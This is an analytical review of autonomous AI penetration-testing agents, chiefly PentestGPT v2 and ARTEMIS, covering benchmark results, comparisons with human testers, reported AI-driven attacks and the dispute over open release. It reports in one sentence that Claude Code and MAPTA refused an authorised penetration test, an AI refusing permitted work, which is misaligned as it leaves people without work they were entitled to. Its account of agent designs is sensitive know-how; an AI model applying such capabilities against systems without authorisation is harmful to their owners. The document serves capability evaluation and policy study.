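v2's highest XBOW score was 91%, in the best of three runs with Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode. The three runs averaged 89%. With either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, v2 also rooted 12 of the 13 machines and took over 4 of the 5 GOAD hosts. As intended, it switched paths sooner, after 5.1 steps compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT.

On the hard machine Falafel, the original PentestGPT obtained password hashes (scrambled passwords) and made 47 failed attempts to crack them. When v2 failed in the same way, its difficulty score rose, so it looked for another way to log in and found one in its documentation library. The researchers credit v2's planning, but v2 also needed the library, and this example can't show which mattered more.

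They also entered v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a live HackTheBox season between May and August 2025. It solved 10 of 13 new machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. This is the best evidence that v2 does more than repeat published solutions, because none were available during the season. But no other agent took part for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much v2's design contributed.

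The component tests add one part at a time to the bare loop, again with GPT-5.2.

| Configuration | XBOW tasks solved | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools and library | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped most on the short XBOW tasks and not at all on the network, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the difficulty scores and the tree search were added together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. The closest to a separate test comes from the tuning runs, which used GPT-4o. Sub-task completion fell from 73.8% to 68.4% when the researchers stopped penalising difficult paths in choosing what to do next. The penalty therefore added 5.4 percentage points, a useful gain but a modest one for the paper's central idea.

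The only machine v2 failed to root was PlayerTwo, which runs a custom game protocol with no public documentation. After three failed attempts, v2 abandoned the right path because it gives novel problems the same high difficulty score as hopeless ones. In the live season, it solved every easy and medium machine but neither of the two rated "insane". The tests had no active defenders, who could plant false clues, and covered no mobile or cloud systems. A GOAD run cost about $28.50, compared with $0.18 for a typical XBOW task.

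### Tests on newer models

The 2026 paper concludes that planning aids provide value that better models cannot replace. It bases this on v2's wide lead on three models, with thinking mode on or off. But all three models belong to roughly the same generation, and the original PentestGPT also had a wide lead over plain models in its own year.

In July, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) reported in *Baselines Before Architecture* that they had run Codex on all 104 XBOW tasks without any security-specific additions. Over two passes, it averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. A plain coding agent on a newer model therefore beat v2's best published score. Adding security instructions to the prompt didn't help. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks in each pass without them and between 58 and 68 with them.

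The GPT-5.2 figure is the fairest test of the design, because v2 used the same model. Dhakal and colleagues put v2's lead at 5.2 points, but they compared an average with v2's best run. Using v2's average of 83%, the lead is about 3 points. The bare loop in the 2026 paper was evidently a poor stand-in for a good general agent, since Codex closed about 26 points of the 31-point gap between that loop and v2. The comparison is still rough because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun v2, they had to repair about 40 of the targets, and Codex probably spent more per task.

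The project's own result from December 2025 is consistent with this. PentestGPT v1.0, which has fixed stages around a coding agent and none of v2's difficulty scores, solved 90 of 104 tasks (86.5%), slightly more than v2 did with GPT-5.2. A good coding agent with a current model therefore seems to provide most of what v2 offers on short web tasks. The claim about planning is more plausible for long tests, but Dhakal and colleagues did not run Codex on the 13 machines or on GOAD.

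Lovelace and colleagues looked at longer tests in September 2026. With Kimi K2.5, the original design stalled on the practice machines Bob and Tr0ll after about half of the 14 sub-tasks. The Supervisor-Executor agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, solved both in every trial. Because both the model and the design changed, the improvement can't be credited to either. The researchers also gave each system an extra record of what it had already explored, but neither solved more. They tested the original design this way only on Metasploitable 2, where the record nearly tripled the model's thinking time per step.

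In the three stalled runs, Kimi usually had the information it needed but kept varying a tactic that had failed. It forgot earlier work in one run, but that wasn't what finally stopped it. The newer agent had a similar problem on Enigma, a longer HackTheBox machine. In three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent used up its 60 decisions, almost entirely on surveying and testing services. It never repeated a task, so it wasn't forgetting. Two runs never tried an exploit, and the third tried four without getting in.

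This supports the 2026 paper's finding that poor planning persists in strong models, though the evidence comes from very few runs. It is weaker support for the paper's proposed fix. The Supervisor can add only one task at a time, which may itself encourage endless small checks, and Lovelace and colleagues did not test this by trying a plain coding agent on Enigma. They also did not try v2, whose difficulty scores are meant for this situation.

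## What the study shows about AI's offensive cyber capability

"Automated penetration testing" can mean three things. A system may advise a person, who then carries out the attack. It may run steps that someone set in advance, as a vulnerability scanner does. Or it may act autonomously, choosing its own intermediate goals and steps and revising them as results come in.

The original PentestGPT only gave advice. Deng and colleagues make this unclear when they write that, in their trials, the model "completes the entire penetration testing process autonomously". PentestGPT v1.0 and v2 do act autonomously, but a person still sets the overall goal, such as gaining root access to a particular machine.

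The 2024 trials show that GPT-4 could give a skilled tester useful advice, mostly on easy practice machines. They can't show what AI could do without the tester. An AI adviser can work only as fast as the person at the keyboard and relies on that person to handle anything unexpected. An autonomous agent has neither limit, and its owner can run many copies at once.

### Ten professionals on a live network

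*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of autonomous agents with people. Ten security professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours. The researchers left out PentestGPT because they wanted only fully autonomous systems.

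Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that divides up the test, sub-agents that carry out the tasks (up to eight at a time in this study), and a module that checks findings before submission. To deal with context loss, it keeps a task list and notes and summarises its progress between sessions, much as PentestGPT uses its task tree.

Each vulnerability was worth 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. This scoring favours difficult vulnerabilities more than an ordinary penetration test would.

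| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version beat five of the professionals, one by only 0.2 points. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while surveying the network.

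The abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version ran on GPT-5 alone. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop it, or the time needed to weed out false alarms.

The two ARTEMIS versions submitted 22 findings, of which 7 were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the site had sent it back to the login page.

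ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a remote-control system they operated through a browser. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load the page.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests it had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out an attack.

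The ranking is rough because each agent has a single score, the sample is too small for statistical tests, and the top professional had done a lot of surveying before the official start. The ranking is still good evidence that an agent can compete with professionals on a real network.

### The model and the tool around it

GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent, 38.6 in Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tools. Part of the difference is how long each tool kept working. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for the full ten hours that counted.

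Tests for dangerous abilities measure a model together with the tool the evaluator used, so a low score may only mean that nobody has built the right tool yet. In an early example, PentestGPT's design increased the number of sub-tasks GPT-4 completed by 58.6% without any change to the model.

Short tests can hide how much the choice of tool matters. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance.

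Evaluators therefore need to test a model on long tasks in the best available tools, and repeat the test as the tools improve. This is most urgent for open models, because their developers can't recall them if someone later builds a better tool.

### Do practice results carry over to real systems?

The argument that work like PentestGPT signals a growing threat depends on three claims: that results on practice machines carry over to real systems, that the tools help people who could not attack systems without them, and that attackers benefit more than defenders do.

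The PentestGPT study only weakly supports the claim about real systems, because each of its machines has a way in and the models may have memorised some of the solutions. Contest-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability, according to He and colleagues. They cite PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark in which every agent scored zero on the tasks that involved a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Lin and colleagues used a real university network, but its IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

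Newer models have done well in more realistic settings. In July 2026, the security company Cato Networks gave GPT-5.5 a single instruction to attack a laboratory copy of a typical company network. Palmer (2026) reports in *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* that the model went from reconnaissance to administrator control in about 40 minutes, changing its approach when an expected path failed. It was fast partly because the run drew on lessons from six earlier scenarios. Cato cautions that the test is not evidence that the model discovers new kinds of attack, and that the results may not apply to every company.

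The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had to keep making its tests harder. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded even the faster trend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have since solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which AISI had planted no flaw. This largely answers the objection that agents succeed only where someone has planted a flaw for them to find.

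Real attacks are the most direct evidence of AI's offensive cyber capability. In October 2026, Arghire (2026) reported in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* that Storm-0940, a state-sponsored group linked to China, had used the AI penetration-testing tool Artex against hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them. AI tools evidently work on some real systems, but it is much less clear how well they work against well-defended ones.

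### Do the tools create new attackers?

In a forecast for the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give a wider range of state and non-state groups the ability to break into systems. Cato's Guy Waizel likewise told Palmer that combining a model with proven tools reduces the hands-on expertise an attacker needs.

But the people in the studies were already experts. Certified testers operated PentestGPT, and security researchers set up ARTEMIS and the Cato test. A direct test would give beginners the same targets with and without an AI tool, which neither Deng and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tried. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that results from the strongest models still depended on how well people directed and checked them. GPT-5.5's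 single-instruction attack two months later weakens that objection, though experts had done the preparation.

The NCSC's account of recent attacks suggests that they come mainly from people who could already attack. In a post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use autonomous tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarises its explanation that attackers combine freely available attack tools with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and the tools give them no ability that a typical attacker would lack, but the attacks are faster, cheaper and more thorough.

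The threat can therefore grow even if the number of attackers doesn't. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described how one criminal used a team of agents to collect thousands of logins in under six hours. The evidence for this kind of growth is strong. It is plausible that the tools also turn beginners into capable attackers, but that claim is mostly untested.

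### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Defenders can run the same models on their own software and fix the vulnerabilities they find. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this purpose. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, when Anthropic's programme began, and 262% above it in May.

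Epoch AI warns that some of this increase may reflect spending rather than a better model, since the programme included up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's flaws.

The improvement in writing exploits was clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Better exploit writing probably helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often fix a flaw without one. It also helps defenders by showing which reported flaws are real. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster.

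A month after Mythos Preview's release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security experts thought the alarm was excessive. As late as 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being discovered. The rise that the NCSC reported three weeks later doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, rather than the newly discovered flaws that software companies were fixing.

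For now, attackers probably have the advantage. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. However, the NCSC also says that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Attackers therefore have an advantage mostly over organisations that neglect basic security, but they could gain one over others if their tools become harder to detect.

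### The dispute over open release

Deng and colleagues present PentestGPT, which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency helped to fund, as a contribution to defence. They acknowledge that people could misuse the tool, so they promote ethical guidelines, monitor its use, and work with security communities to prevent misuse.

These measures can't stop a determined attacker. Guidelines affect only people who choose to follow them. Usage tracking is on by default in the current release, but a user can turn it off with a single setting, and anyone can copy the code and remove it. The data that Deng and colleagues collect is anonymous and includes the type of target, the tools used and whether the agent found a flag, but no command output or credentials. This protects the clients of honest testers but makes the data nearly useless for identifying attackers. Model refusals didn't reliably prevent misuse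 either.

Withdrawing a tool after release doesn't solve the problem either. The security company ThreatBook discontinued its open-source tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It to Automate Attacks* (2026). A search of news reports found no documented misuse of PentestGPT itself.

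Lin and colleagues, who also released their agent, make the fullest case for openness. They argue that human testing is too expensive to do continuously and that many organisations have no access to the closed commercial agents. They say open tools also give regulators evidence and let other researchers check results. They think one more release adds little danger, because similar tools already exist and are easy to build. Other teams have reached the opposite conclusion and withheld their code.

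The argument's weak point is its claim that one more release adds little. Every developer can make that claim, and their releases together create the ready supply of tools that the NCSC describes. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models has in any case made restricting such capabilities futile. If so, withholding a tool would mainly deprive defenders of it.

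The case for releasing the original PentestGPT is convincing. It could only advise, so it gave attackers far less help than today's autonomous tools do. The case is harder to make for an agent like ARTEMIS, which greatly improved GPT-5's results on a real network and doesn't need a person to carry out its instructions.
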